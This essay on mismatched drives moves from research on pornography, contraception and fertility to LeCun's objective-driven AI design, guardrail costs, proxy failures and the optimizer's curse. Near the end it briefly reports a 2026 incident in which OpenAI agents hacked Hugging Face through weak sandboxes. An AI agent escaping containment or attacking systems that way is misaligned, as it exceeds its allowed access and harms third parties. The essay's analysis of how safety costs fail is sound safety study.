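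Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys of individuals. Mark Regnerus and colleagues found in 2017 that American men who had had less partnered sex tended to masturbate more. The men may have been making up for sex they were not getting, or masturbating may have led them to stop looking for it. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer followed married Americans over several years. Those who began watching pornography between two interviews had an 11 per cent chance of divorcing by the next one, compared with 6 per cent for those who did not begin. Pornography may have damaged some marriages, but some people may have started watching because their marriage was already failing.

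Economists have come closer to an experiment by using the uneven spread of broadband, which reached some places early for technical reasons. Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that in Germany broadband raised the number of births among highly educated women over 25, probably by making it easier to work from home. Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst found that in the United States broadband accounted for at least 7 per cent of the fall in teenage births between 1999 and 2007. Broadband also gives people access to job advertisements, dating sites and information about contraception, so neither study isolates the effect of pornography. But the German increase would be hard to explain if pornography greatly reduced births in general.

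Pornography is certainly an empty cue, and it offers more novelty than people could have encountered in ancestral environments. The evidence does not yet support calling it supernormal, and nobody has measured its effect on how many children people have.

### Sexual desire as a proxy for reproduction

Arguments about AI often use the example of contraception. Before it was reliable, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would leave descendants whether or not they wanted any, so there was little selection for a strong desire to have descendants. Once people could have sex without conceiving, the desire for sex no longer reliably led to children.

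People often want sex when they do not want a child. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 48 per cent of the world's pregnancies are unintended. To test the evolutionary claim, a researcher also needs to find people whose sexual behaviour would once have given them more children than other people had, but no longer does.

In many earlier societies, rich and powerful men had more wives and more children than other men. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, showed that in modern cities wealthier and more successful people generally have fewer children than others. The only exceptions he found were the generations who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining called the lower fertility of successful people the central theoretical problem of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, because people in favourable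 circumstances were not using them to have more children.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, answered that contraception and monogamy had hidden the connection. He asked men in Quebec about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula. If a man has n partners in some period and has sex Pᵢ times with partner i, and each act has the same probability p of causing a conception, his number of potential conceptions is

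NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ], summed over all n partners.

Each term is the chance that one partner conceives at least once. Suppose p is 0.03. A man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.95. A man who has sex 25 times with each of four women scores 4 × (1 − 0.97²⁵), or about 2.13. Both men have sex 100 times, but the second man's estimate is more than twice as high because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again.

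Among Pérusse's 433 men, status did not correlate with actual number of children once he allowed for age (r = 0.00). Its correlation with potential conceptions was weak (r = 0.16) but unlikely to be due to chance. Among unmarried men in their thirties, that correlation was 0.63. Pérusse reports that status explained as much as 62 per cent of the variation in potential conceptions, but a correlation of 0.63 corresponds to about 40 per cent, and the whole-sample correlation of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 per cent.

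Kanazawa points out that Pérusse's sample, which Pérusse calls representative, consisted of acquaintances of students at two universities, all of them white, French-speaking and from families settled in Quebec for at least two generations. Some subgroups contained only 8 or 14 men.

Kanazawa repeated the analysis on a nationally representative survey of Americans. Men with higher incomes had sex more often and had had more partners since age eighteen. Unmarried women's incomes made no difference to their number of recent partners. The effects were small. Income, age, race, marriage and religion together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in men's lifetime number of partners.

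Both studies also assume that men would have had the same sex lives without contraception. That is doubtful, since many women would presumably have been more cautious about casual sex if it could easily have left them pregnant. The studies show that high-status men have somewhat more sex and more partners, but any estimate of how many children this would have led to without contraception is a guess.

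### Richer men do have more children

The puzzle Pérusse tried to solve may also be smaller than it looked. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing of Swedish men*, used official registers covering almost everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970 who survived and stayed in the country. He added up what each person had earned or received over several decades, which measures wealth much better than one year's pay. In every generation he studied, men with higher incomes had more children. Those with the lowest incomes averaged fewer than 1.5, while those with higher incomes averaged well over two. Among women born in 1940, richer women had slightly fewer children, but by the 1960 generation those with somewhat above-average incomes had the most.

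Most of the difference comes from people with no children or only one, who tend to have low incomes. There is a hint of the same pattern in Kanazawa's American data. He found a very slight negative correlation between men's income and their number of children, but only after adjusting for whether they were married. He also found that richer men were much more likely to marry. If money helps a man have children mainly by helping him find a wife, an analysis that holds marriage constant hides most of that effect.

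*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* reports that among white men in the United States, a higher income made a first or second birth more likely and a third less likely. Among white women, a higher income in the previous year made all three less likely. N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility* cites other recent studies, from the United States and Finland, that agree with the Swedish results.

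Kolk's results weaken Vining's argument because they show that successful men have more children than less successful men in at least one rich country with easy access to contraception. Kolk does not claim that money causes births. Fathers may work harder or win more promotions, and men with poor health or few social skills may struggle to find both a good job and a partner.

*A matter of time*, a study of marriages and cohabiting relationships in Finland up to the age of 46, raises a difficulty for Pérusse's formula, which gives men higher scores for having more partners. People who had at least one such relationship had more children than those who had none. Among those who had ever lived with a partner, more relationships generally went with fewer children, except for men in the poorest quarter of the population. More time spent in relationships went with more children. Contraception may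 have changed which behaviour leads to more children, or lasting partnerships may always have mattered more than Pérusse assumed.

### Families shrank before the pill

Good contraceptives alone do not explain small families. French couples began to have fewer children in the second half of the eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most of Europe. Rubber condoms did not go on sale until the 1850s. By 1900, French women were having fewer than three children on average, six decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

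They seem to have relied mainly on withdrawal. In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets" unknown to any animal but man had reached the countryside. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) notes that withdrawal and other natural methods have been important in many countries' fertility declines, and that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction somehow.

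Withdrawal adds no pleasure to sex and requires a man to stop when his desire to continue is strongest. Couples who did this for years must have had a powerful reason to avoid another child. They noticed the consequences of sex and acted against their sexual drive, so their behavior does not fit well with the account in which people blindly follow that drive while technology removes the consequences.

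Better contraceptive methods do reduce fertility where people already want fewer children. From 1977, health workers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, brought contraceptives and health care for mothers and children to homes in about half of 141 villages. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in these villages than in the rest, and that the gap lasted until at least 1996. Since the programme also provided health care, contraceptives may not account for all of the gap. Fertility also fell substantially in the other villages, so much of the decline had causes other than the programme.

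### Wanting children

Most people want children at some point in their lives, so the claim that selection relied on sexual desire can also be overstated. Many couples who cannot conceive go through years of expensive and often painful fertility treatment, which a desire for sex cannot explain.

In a series of surveys published in 2012, Gary and Sandra Brase studied "baby fever", a sudden emotional and physical longing for a baby. It was more common in women but also occurred in men. It depended mostly on the good and bad feelings people had around babies and on what they thought they would have to give up to have one. Culture may shape much of this, but the surveys suggest that at least some people have a desire for babies distinct from their desire for sex.

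Attachment to babies has a clearer sign stimulus. Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks set off caring behaviour in adults. In a 2009 study, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to strengthen or weaken these features, and showed them to 16 women who had never given birth. The women's nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when the features were stronger. This system responds to babies who are already there, so as long as sex regularly led to babies, it would have prompted adults to care for them without anyone planning to become a parent.

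Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having a baby, whose presence would have triggered attachment. The wish for a child remains, but it has to compete with work, money and the search for a suitable partner before any child exists. Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer found that women born in the early 1970s in Europe and the United States generally had fewer children than women of their generation had planned in their early twenties. Low fertility is therefore partly due to people having fewer children than they wanted, which an account based only on misfiring sexual desire leaves out.

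### Small families as a strategy

Some evolutionary anthropologists doubt that small families are a misfire. Parents have limited time and money, so each additional child leaves less for the others. If children from small families did well enough, parents with few children could end up with more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than parents with many.

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why the trade-off may have become sharper in modern economies. Children no longer help produce food, relatives who might have looked after them live further away, and a good job requires many years of education. Parents can also be fairly confident that a child they invest in will survive.

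In one of two rival accounts of these facts, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these used to help their children survive and reproduce, and to limit their families when children would get in the way. Today almost all children in rich countries survive, and parents can keep spending on education almost without limit, so the old strategy produces successful children but too few of them. In this account, the drive that misfires is ambition for oneself and one's children, because its effect on reproduction has changed.

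On the other account, the strategy still works, but the benefit takes several generations to appear. A family that keeps its wealth together might marry better, or survive a famine or an economic collapse that wipes out poorer families. Colleran notes that researchers who modelled such scenarios found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families end up with more descendants.

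Parents with two children have as many grandchildren as parents with four only if their children have twice as many children each. Collins makes the general point in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that investment in children increases fitness only if it eventually leads to more descendants.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using data on 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They traced the parents' family size and social position and followed all the descendants in official registers until the end of 2009.

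Small families did help children succeed socially and economically. Children from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and family incomes as adults 0.21 standard deviations higher, than those from families with seven or more, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other circumstances. They were also considerably more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest in well-off families, and much of it reached the grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though it weakened over the generations.

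Bolund et al. (2017) found that growing up in a small family did not improve people's reproductive success, or that of their children and grandchildren. High fertility also did not reduce later generations' chances of survival or mating.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of children that descendant could still expect to have by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, which is ½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on. They then added up the results. A granddaughter likely to have two more children adds 0.5, and a daughter past childbearing adds nothing, because her children are counted separately. In Uppsala, the number of children a person had strongly predicted this total, and people who had fewer children left fewer descendants.

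This is good evidence against the idea that small families increase reproductive success within four generations, and it agrees with Kaplan's account. It can't rule out a benefit that appears only in a catastrophe, since Sweden was at peace for the whole period and had a generous welfare state for most of it. But if catastrophes come only every few centuries, the benefit would have to be enormous to make up for the losses in every ordinary generation.

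Another explanation is cultural, that people acquire their ideas about family size from one another. Colleran describes models in which prestigious jobs demand long training and leave little time for children. Others admire the people who get those jobs and copy them, including their small families. In a different model, relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than friends and colleagues do, so family sizes fall as people move away from their kin. Such models can explain why low fertility spreads even to people who gain nothing from it. However, most of them assume that high-status people already have fewer children, which itself needs explaining and is no longer true of Swedish men.

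Colleran also says there is almost no theoretical work on contraception as an evolutionary mismatch, although many evolutionary psychologists see it that way. The familiar explanation based on sexual desire probably accounts for part of the decline, but researchers have developed and tested it much less than competing explanations.

### Is selection responding?

If people who have more children pass on whatever led them to do so, fertility should eventually rise again. With contraception available, the number of children a person has probably depends more on a strong wish for children, or on religious beliefs that encourage large families, than on sexual desire.

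Family size runs in families, though not strongly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites an early study of the British upper classes in which mother-daughter correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) reports that the link between parents' and children's fertility is substantial and has been growing.

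Some of the variation in how many children people have is genetic. In 1999, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found that genes influenced the number of children Danish twins had, but that the strength of the influence depended on the twins' sex and when they were born. In 2023, Iain Mathieson and colleagues identified 43 places in the genome linked to how many children people have or whether they have any, each with a very small effect.

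Even weak inheritance can raise average fertility, because large families contribute more members to the next generation. If couples have an average of m children with variance v, the average child grows up in a family of m + v/m children. With m = 1.8 and v = 1.62, that is 2.7 children, or 0.9 more than the average couple has. If a fifth of that difference passes to the next generation, average fertility rises by 0.18, from 1.8 to 1.98, in about thirty years. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that nothing else changes.

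In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page published a forecast of world population that treated fertility as heritable. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries with small families would settle near a long-term average. In Collins and Page's model, fertility in those countries rose because children from large families made up a growing share of each generation. The model therefore projected a larger world population than the UN had forecast.

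Kolk and colleagues reached a more conditional answer by treating family size as something people learn. Colleran summarises two versions of their model. In the first, children reliably adopt their parents' preferences, and large families eventually take over even though most people initially prefer small ones. In the second, children follow their parents less closely and people can hold several preferences at once. Small families can then persist, but only while new ways of life that compete with having children keep emerging, because selection gradually favours people who resist the old ones.

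A group with large families can also fail to grow if too many of its children leave. Suppose each couple in a religious community has four children. If half of them leave as adults, two remain to replace their parents, and the community stays the same size. If nine in ten remain, it grows by 80 per cent in a generation. The Amish of North America have large families and keep most of their children, and their numbers have been doubling about every twenty years, to around 400,000 in 2025. They are still a tiny share of the population, and nobody knows whether they could keep their way of life if they were a large share.

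In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso warn against expecting a recovery. They found 26 countries where average lifetime births per woman had fallen below 1.9 since 1950, and in none of them did the average later rise above two. This is strong evidence against selection restoring larger families soon. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because most of these countries have had low fertility for only one or two generations, and a rise of 0.1 or 0.2 births per woman each generation would be easy to miss while other changes were pushing births down.

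## LeCun's intrinsic cost: drives written by an engineer

Natural selection shaped the drives of gulls and people. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed artificial agents whose drives engineers would write in advance. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published the proposal. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a complete agent and explains how its parts would work together. LeCun calls it a position paper and credits almost all of the individual ideas to earlier researchers.

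### One planning step

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from across the kitchen, and the shortest route runs past a hot stove.

An encoder, the neural network that handles perception, first turns the robot's camera images and other sensor readings into a state s[0]. This is a list of numbers describing what matters about the kitchen for the task. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, then proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model, a network trained to predict what follows from an action, works out where each one would lead:

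s[t + 1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

Each predicted state goes back into the world model with the next action, which produces a whole imagined journey across the kitchen. The cost module gives every state on that journey a single number, C(s), for how bad it is for the agent. The total for the plan is

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The planner now revises the actions to lower F. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input would alter its output. The planner can then work backwards from F to the actions and find which adjustments would reduce it. Where the choices are discrete, such as left or right, it can search through them instead. Once the robot has a plan with a low F, it carries out only the first action or first few, looks at the kitchen again and plans again. Engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive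 control, for decades. LeCun's version relies on a world model that the agent learns, largely by watching.

That world model predicts the same kind of abstract description that the encoder produces, rather than images, and leaves out whatever is too hard to forecast. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not how each leaf by the road will move. When the future is uncertain, the world model can produce several versions of it, and the planner can look for actions that do well on average and can also try to avoid large risks.

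Planning this way is slow, so LeCun adds a faster mode in which a separate network, the policy, chooses an action directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost module. The agent trains the policy to reproduce what the planner would have chosen, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking about it.

### The cost formulas

The cost of a state has two parts,

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

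IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed function that engineers write. TC is the critic, a trained function that predicts future intrinsic cost and can also measure progress towards a goal. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s).

Each term gives the agent one drive. The configurator, a module that sets up the rest of the agent for the current task, can raise or lower the weights u and v.

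In the kitchen, suppose the intrinsic cost has terms for heat and energy use, and the critic has a term for the distance left to the cup. The values below are invented, and each is the sum over a whole journey. Energy use and distance both have a weight of 1.

| Route | Heat | Energy use | Distance left | Total if heat has weight 2 | Total if heat has weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
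| Past the stove | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Around the table | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.95 |

The robot goes around the table when the heat term has the higher weight and past the stove when it has the lower one, although the term is the same. A good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another, as with the cues that add up in a bird's response to an egg.

LeCun suggests that the configurator should change only the weights in the intrinsic cost, because more complex adjustments could make the basic drives, including terms that serve as "safety guardrails", hard to control. But changing the weights can still nearly switch off a safety term, unless the engineers also set a minimum for its weight.

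### The drives on the list

Some of the terms LeCun suggests correspond to bodily drives. "Pain" would measure excessive force on the robot's body or dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity. "Hunger" would rise as the battery ran down, and another term would penalise using too much power. A legged robot might feel "good" when standing up, so that it learns to walk. The design could also penalise handling dangerous tools. Meta AI's summary of the design adds a penalty for violating hard-coded rules of behaviour.

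Other, social terms would make the agent seek human company, find praise and signs of joy in people nearby rewarding, and find signs of their pain aversive. LeCun compares this to empathy in social animals. He offers all these terms as possibilities, without formulas. A formula for battery charge would be easy to write, but there is no agreed formula for joy.

Curiosity would drive the agent to gather varied experience for its world model. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how this might work. An agent that can estimate how reliable its predictions are should try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model if it turns out to be wrong. LeCun's example is a baby of about eight months who keeps throwing toys off a high chair to see whether they all fall. In a robot, a curiosity term would favour unfamiliar states, where engineers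 have had the least chance to test the other terms.

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. He suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger come from something like the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation, which involve anticipating what will happen, come from something like the critic. He describes these parallels as somewhat speculative. The comparison with the amygdala is loose in one respect, because rats need the amygdala to learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock, and LeCun's intrinsic cost cannot learn.

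### What is fixed and what learns

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside changes can alter it, to prevent "behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behaviour. An agent that could retrain its own battery alarm could make itself comfortable by no longer registering an empty battery. With a fixed alarm, it can lower the cost only by acting on the battery or on what the alarm detects.

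An agent with fixed drives can still behave flexibly. LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming the behaviour directly, because a fixed routine can become useless in unexpected conditions, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. For example, a robot with a hunger term in its cost can find another charger if someone moves the old one.

Nearly everything around the intrinsic cost learns. The encoder learns to describe the world and the world model learns to predict it. The critic learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. In the simplest version, it takes a remembered state from time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ, and training reduces the squared error

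(IC(s[τ + δ]) − TC(s[τ]))².

If a robot overheated a minute after entering a boiler room, the critic would learn to assign a high cost to the room itself. The agent could then avoid the room without simulating the next minute in detail. But the critic only learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so if the intrinsic cost leaves out some kind of harm, the critic learns to predict no cost from it.

### Three ways to write a term

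The intrinsic cost is a function of the state, which comes from the encoder or the world model. How much of a drive is fixed therefore depends on how engineers write it.

The simplest kind of term reads a physical sensor. Engineers could put a thermometer on the robot's arm and assign a high cost to any reading above 60 degrees. Nothing the agent learns would change that threshold. The term would still fail if the heat were somewhere else, such as in a motor far from the thermometer or in a pan that the robot was holding against someone's hand. A thermometer also measures only the present, so to plan, the agent needs to predict what it would read in a future state. If the world model underestimates that reading, the cost will stay low until the arm is already hot.

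Engineers could instead write a rule over learned features, such as a high cost for any state in which a blade is within a metre of a person. The rule is exact and easy to inspect, but it depends on the encoder to find the person and the blade. The encoder may fail to detect someone lying under a blanket, and the rule would then give a low cost to a dangerous state even though the rule itself is correct.

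Engineers would probably have to train a detector for something like joy or pain in a human face. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) guesses at how they might do it, though he doubts that including such a detector in the intrinsic cost would make an agent kind. People would watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame on questions such as whether a human was in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The detector would be as fixed as a thermometer, but nobody could tell from inspecting it what it responds to. Its scores would be reliable only for scenes similar to those that people had labelled.

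A frozen detector is also hard to combine with LeCun's world model, which predicts abstract descriptions rather than video frames. A detector trained on frames cannot score an imagined future, so it would have to work on the descriptions instead. If the encoder keeps learning, the same numbers may come to describe something else, and the unchanged detector would then respond to the wrong things. A rule over learned features has the same problem. Engineers could avoid it by freezing the encoder, but the agent would then stop improving at perception. They would also have to make sure that the descriptions keep the details that the safety terms need, such as a slight grimace, which may be as hard to predict as the movement of a leaf but is far more important.

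### The case for guardrail objectives

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a later lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) names the safety terms and gives them a more prominent place. He distinguishes the task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Guardrail objectives apply to every predicted state on the way to the goal, so a plan that reaches a good result by a harmful route is penalized. They also apply at every level of a plan. An agent planning a trip from New York to Paris first has to decide to go to the airport and catch a flight, and then how to find a taxi. Guardrails would apply both to the itinerary and to smaller steps such as walking to the kerb.

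In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that AI systems need something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He argued that engineers should build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of these guardrails, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He said the guardrails would be the machine equivalent of animals' instincts or drives.

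LeCun contrasts this with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn to behave well from examples. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos in January, he argues that nobody can guarantee an LLM's behaviour, because its training covers only a tiny part of the prompts people might type. An objective-driven system would apply its guardrails each time it chose an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous".

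In its strongest form, the argument offers a conditional guarantee, and training on examples offers nothing comparable. If the world model predicts correctly, and the guardrails assign every harmful state a cost greater than anything the agent could gain on its task, then a harmful plan can never have the lowest cost as long as the planner has found a harmless one. This would hold even in situations that nobody had trained the agent for, and no prompt could override it, because a prompt can change the task but not the guardrails.

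LeCun also makes a mathematical argument against LLMs. If each token (roughly a word) has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 37 per cent. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never corrects one, so it poorly describes models that check their work. His point about untested prompts is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how errors accumulate.

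The guarantee also doesn't cover all of LeCun's own design. An agent in the fast mode acts without using the cost module, so a guardrail can influence its actions only through what the policy learned earlier. The phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests that the planner would reject any plan that breaks one, but in the 2022 formula a guardrail is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Engineers could fix both problems by checking fast actions before the robot carries them out and by treating guardrails as strict limits. The guarantee also requires the world model to predict correctly and the guardrails to recognise every kind of harm, which is harder to achieve.

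LeCun regards these as ordinary engineering problems. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful design and regulation have made very safe. On this view, the first guardrails don't have to be perfect, because engineers will learn from failures, as they did with aircraft. This approach is reasonable if early failures are small and easy to notice.

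He has not become more worried since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He may be right about the sandboxes, but the incident doesn't test his guardrails, because those agents did not have them. His remark also applies to the objective-driven agents he proposes, which would do exactly what their costs specify. Their safety would depend on how well engineers had written those costs.

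### What exists in 2026

Researchers have built versions of the encoder, world model and planner and used them together on real robots. In June 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In two laboratories, they gave robot arms pictures of the desired result, and the planner searched for movements that would lead to it. The arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

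The cost in these experiments was the difference between the predicted state and the state in the goal picture. It had no terms for pain, hunger, curiosity or human company, and no guardrail objectives. For longer tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, a job that LeCun's design gives to the configurator.

Two of LeCun's other projects come closer to an intrinsic cost. In 2019 Mikael Henaff, Alfredo Canziani and LeCun trained a driving policy inside a world model learned from recordings of motorway traffic. They wrote the cost by hand, with one term for getting too close to other cars and another for leaving the lane. With only these terms, the policy found actions for which the world model wrongly predicted a low cost. It drove much better once they added a penalty for states in which the world model was uncertain.

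*Navigation World Models*, which Amir Bar, LeCun and colleagues presented in 2025, describes a planner for moving robots. Its cost formula has terms for distance from the goal, forbidden actions and unsafe states. The term for unsafe states is a guardrail objective, although the paper does not call it that. The researchers tested only constraints on how the robot moved, such as making it go forward before turning, so the experiments do not show whether a planner can recognise and avoid danger.

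Other groups have built systems similar to the remaining parts. In 2023 Nicklas Hansen and colleagues released TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model and adds a trained estimate of what will happen after the last predicted step, much as LeCun's critic would. But it learns to predict rewards from data, whereas LeCun wants engineers to write the intrinsic cost as a fixed function. Plan2Explore, an agent that Ramanan Sekar and colleagues built in 2020, plans actions to reach states where its predictions disagree. This is close to LeCun's idea of curiosity.

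In 2022, LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" element of his proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into smaller goals. In a later talk at Davos, according to Stellar Moments, he called planning at several levels at once, as in the trip to Paris, a "completely unsolved problem in AI".

AMI Labs is now trying to develop the whole approach. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and plans to work in fields including robotics, industrial control and health care. LeCun said in June that human-level results would not come next year. The achievements he cites concern prediction. In a talk reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that the V-JEPA models can already detect physically impossible events in video, such as a ball that stops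 in mid-air.

None of these published systems combines fixed drives, a trained critic and a configurator that adjusts their weights. AMI Labs may have an unpublished system that does, and a less prominent group could have built something similar. But the systems LeCun has helped publish have costs with at most a few terms, and none has been used to test a guardrail for empathy or submission to humans.

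## The argument from animal drives to machine costs

With no complete version of LeCun's agent to observe, the reasons for expecting its drives to misfire come mostly from argument. The argument has five premises:

1. A hand-written cost responds to proxies for what its designers care about.
2. The designers tested the cost on a limited range of states.
3. The agent will reach unfamiliar states, outside that range.
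4. In some of those states, the proxy and the purpose come apart.
5. The planner searches for the lowest cost, so it favours states where they come apart in a way that makes the cost too low.

If all five are true, the agent will sometimes carry out a harmful plan because the plan scored well, even though every part works as its engineers intended.

The first four premises have close parallels in the herring gull chick that pecks at a banded rod. The fifth does not, because the chick pecks at a rod that a zoologist holds out but does not look for one. People do search for things that please them, and have spent centuries improving their recipes, for example. A planner resembles people more than gull chicks in this respect.

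### A sensor on a hot day

Suppose a delivery robot can either cross a crowded hall or take a detour around it. It scores each route by the formula

cost = energy + 10 × detected risk to people,

and it detects people with an infrared sensor that picks out anything warmer than its surroundings. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Energy | True risk | Cost when the sensor works | Cost when the sensor fails |
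| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the crowd | 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On a mild day the robot takes the detour. But when the hall is as warm as human skin, people no longer stand out from the background, so the sensor reports no risk and the robot drives into the crowd. The even reading across the hall is an empty cue, because it used to mean that nobody was there.

Even a partial sensor failure can send the robot through the crowd. The robot switches to the hall when the detected risk there falls below 0.3, which happens when the sensor misses more than 40 per cent of the true risk. If engineers raised the weight on risk from 10 to 100, the robot would avoid the crowd until the detected risk fell below 0.03. But no weight helps when the reading is zero, and a high weight magnifies false alarms. With a weight of 100, a warm radiator that registers as a risk of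 0.05 would send the robot on a detour around an empty hall.

False alarms can also be dangerous. If a radiator beside the detour registers as a risk of 0.3, the original weight of 10 raises the cost of that route to 8. The robot then goes through the crowd, even though the sensor in the hall is working correctly.

### How far the premises hold

Some costs measure the purpose itself. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned from games scored by a built-in checkmate detector, and checkmate is a chess player's goal. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that mathematicians have something similar in software that checks formal proofs, but that nobody has a perfect detector for good law, good military strategy or a well-run business. Nobody has one for a safe kitchen either. The first premise applies much more to some of LeCun's terms, such as a detector for joy,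 than to others, such as a battery gauge, which comes close to measuring its purpose.

Limited testing is also a bigger problem for some terms than for others. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a room is hot or crowded, can combine in more than a billion ways, and engineers can try only a few of them. They don't need to try them all if the term is simple. An alarm that goes off above 60 degrees should behave at 75 degrees as it does at 70 and 80, as long as the thermometer works. Engineers can't assume the same of a trained detector, since two scenes that look alike to a person may get very different scores.

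How often an agent meets unfamiliar states depends on its job. Byrnes distinguishes outside changes, such as a colder climate, from changes that animals cause themselves, as when a burrowing species may slowly alter its soil. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor faces mainly outside changes, and engineers can shield it from many of them. An agent that could invent new technology would create unfamiliar states itself, and LeCun's curiosity term would give it a reason to visit them.

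A proxy may still work in an unfamiliar state. A thermometer, for example, works just as well in a kitchen the robot has never seen. When a proxy does fail, it may make the cost too high or too low. An agent that chose its plans at random would be equally likely to encounter either error, but a planner looks for plans with low predicted cost, so it is more likely to encounter errors that make the cost too low.

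### How search adds to error

Suppose the planner compares N plans that are all equally good, and that

estimated cost = true cost + error,

where the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, with an average of zero. Since the true costs are the same, the plan with the lowest estimate is simply the one with the most flattering error.

| Plans compared | How far the chosen plan's estimate falls below its true cost, on average |
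| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 standard deviations |

If a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true cost of 7, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1, it will pick a plan that appears to cost about 4.5. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even though the estimates are right on average.

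Real plans differ in quality, and a longer search usually finds better plans as well as larger underestimates of cost. Suppose that true costs also follow a bell curve and vary twice as much as the errors, with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to cost 5.6 less than the average plan, of which 4.5 is a real saving and 1.1 is error. With 10,000 plans, the real saving rises to 6.9 and the error to 1.7. The error is larger in absolute terms, but the longer search still finds a better plan.

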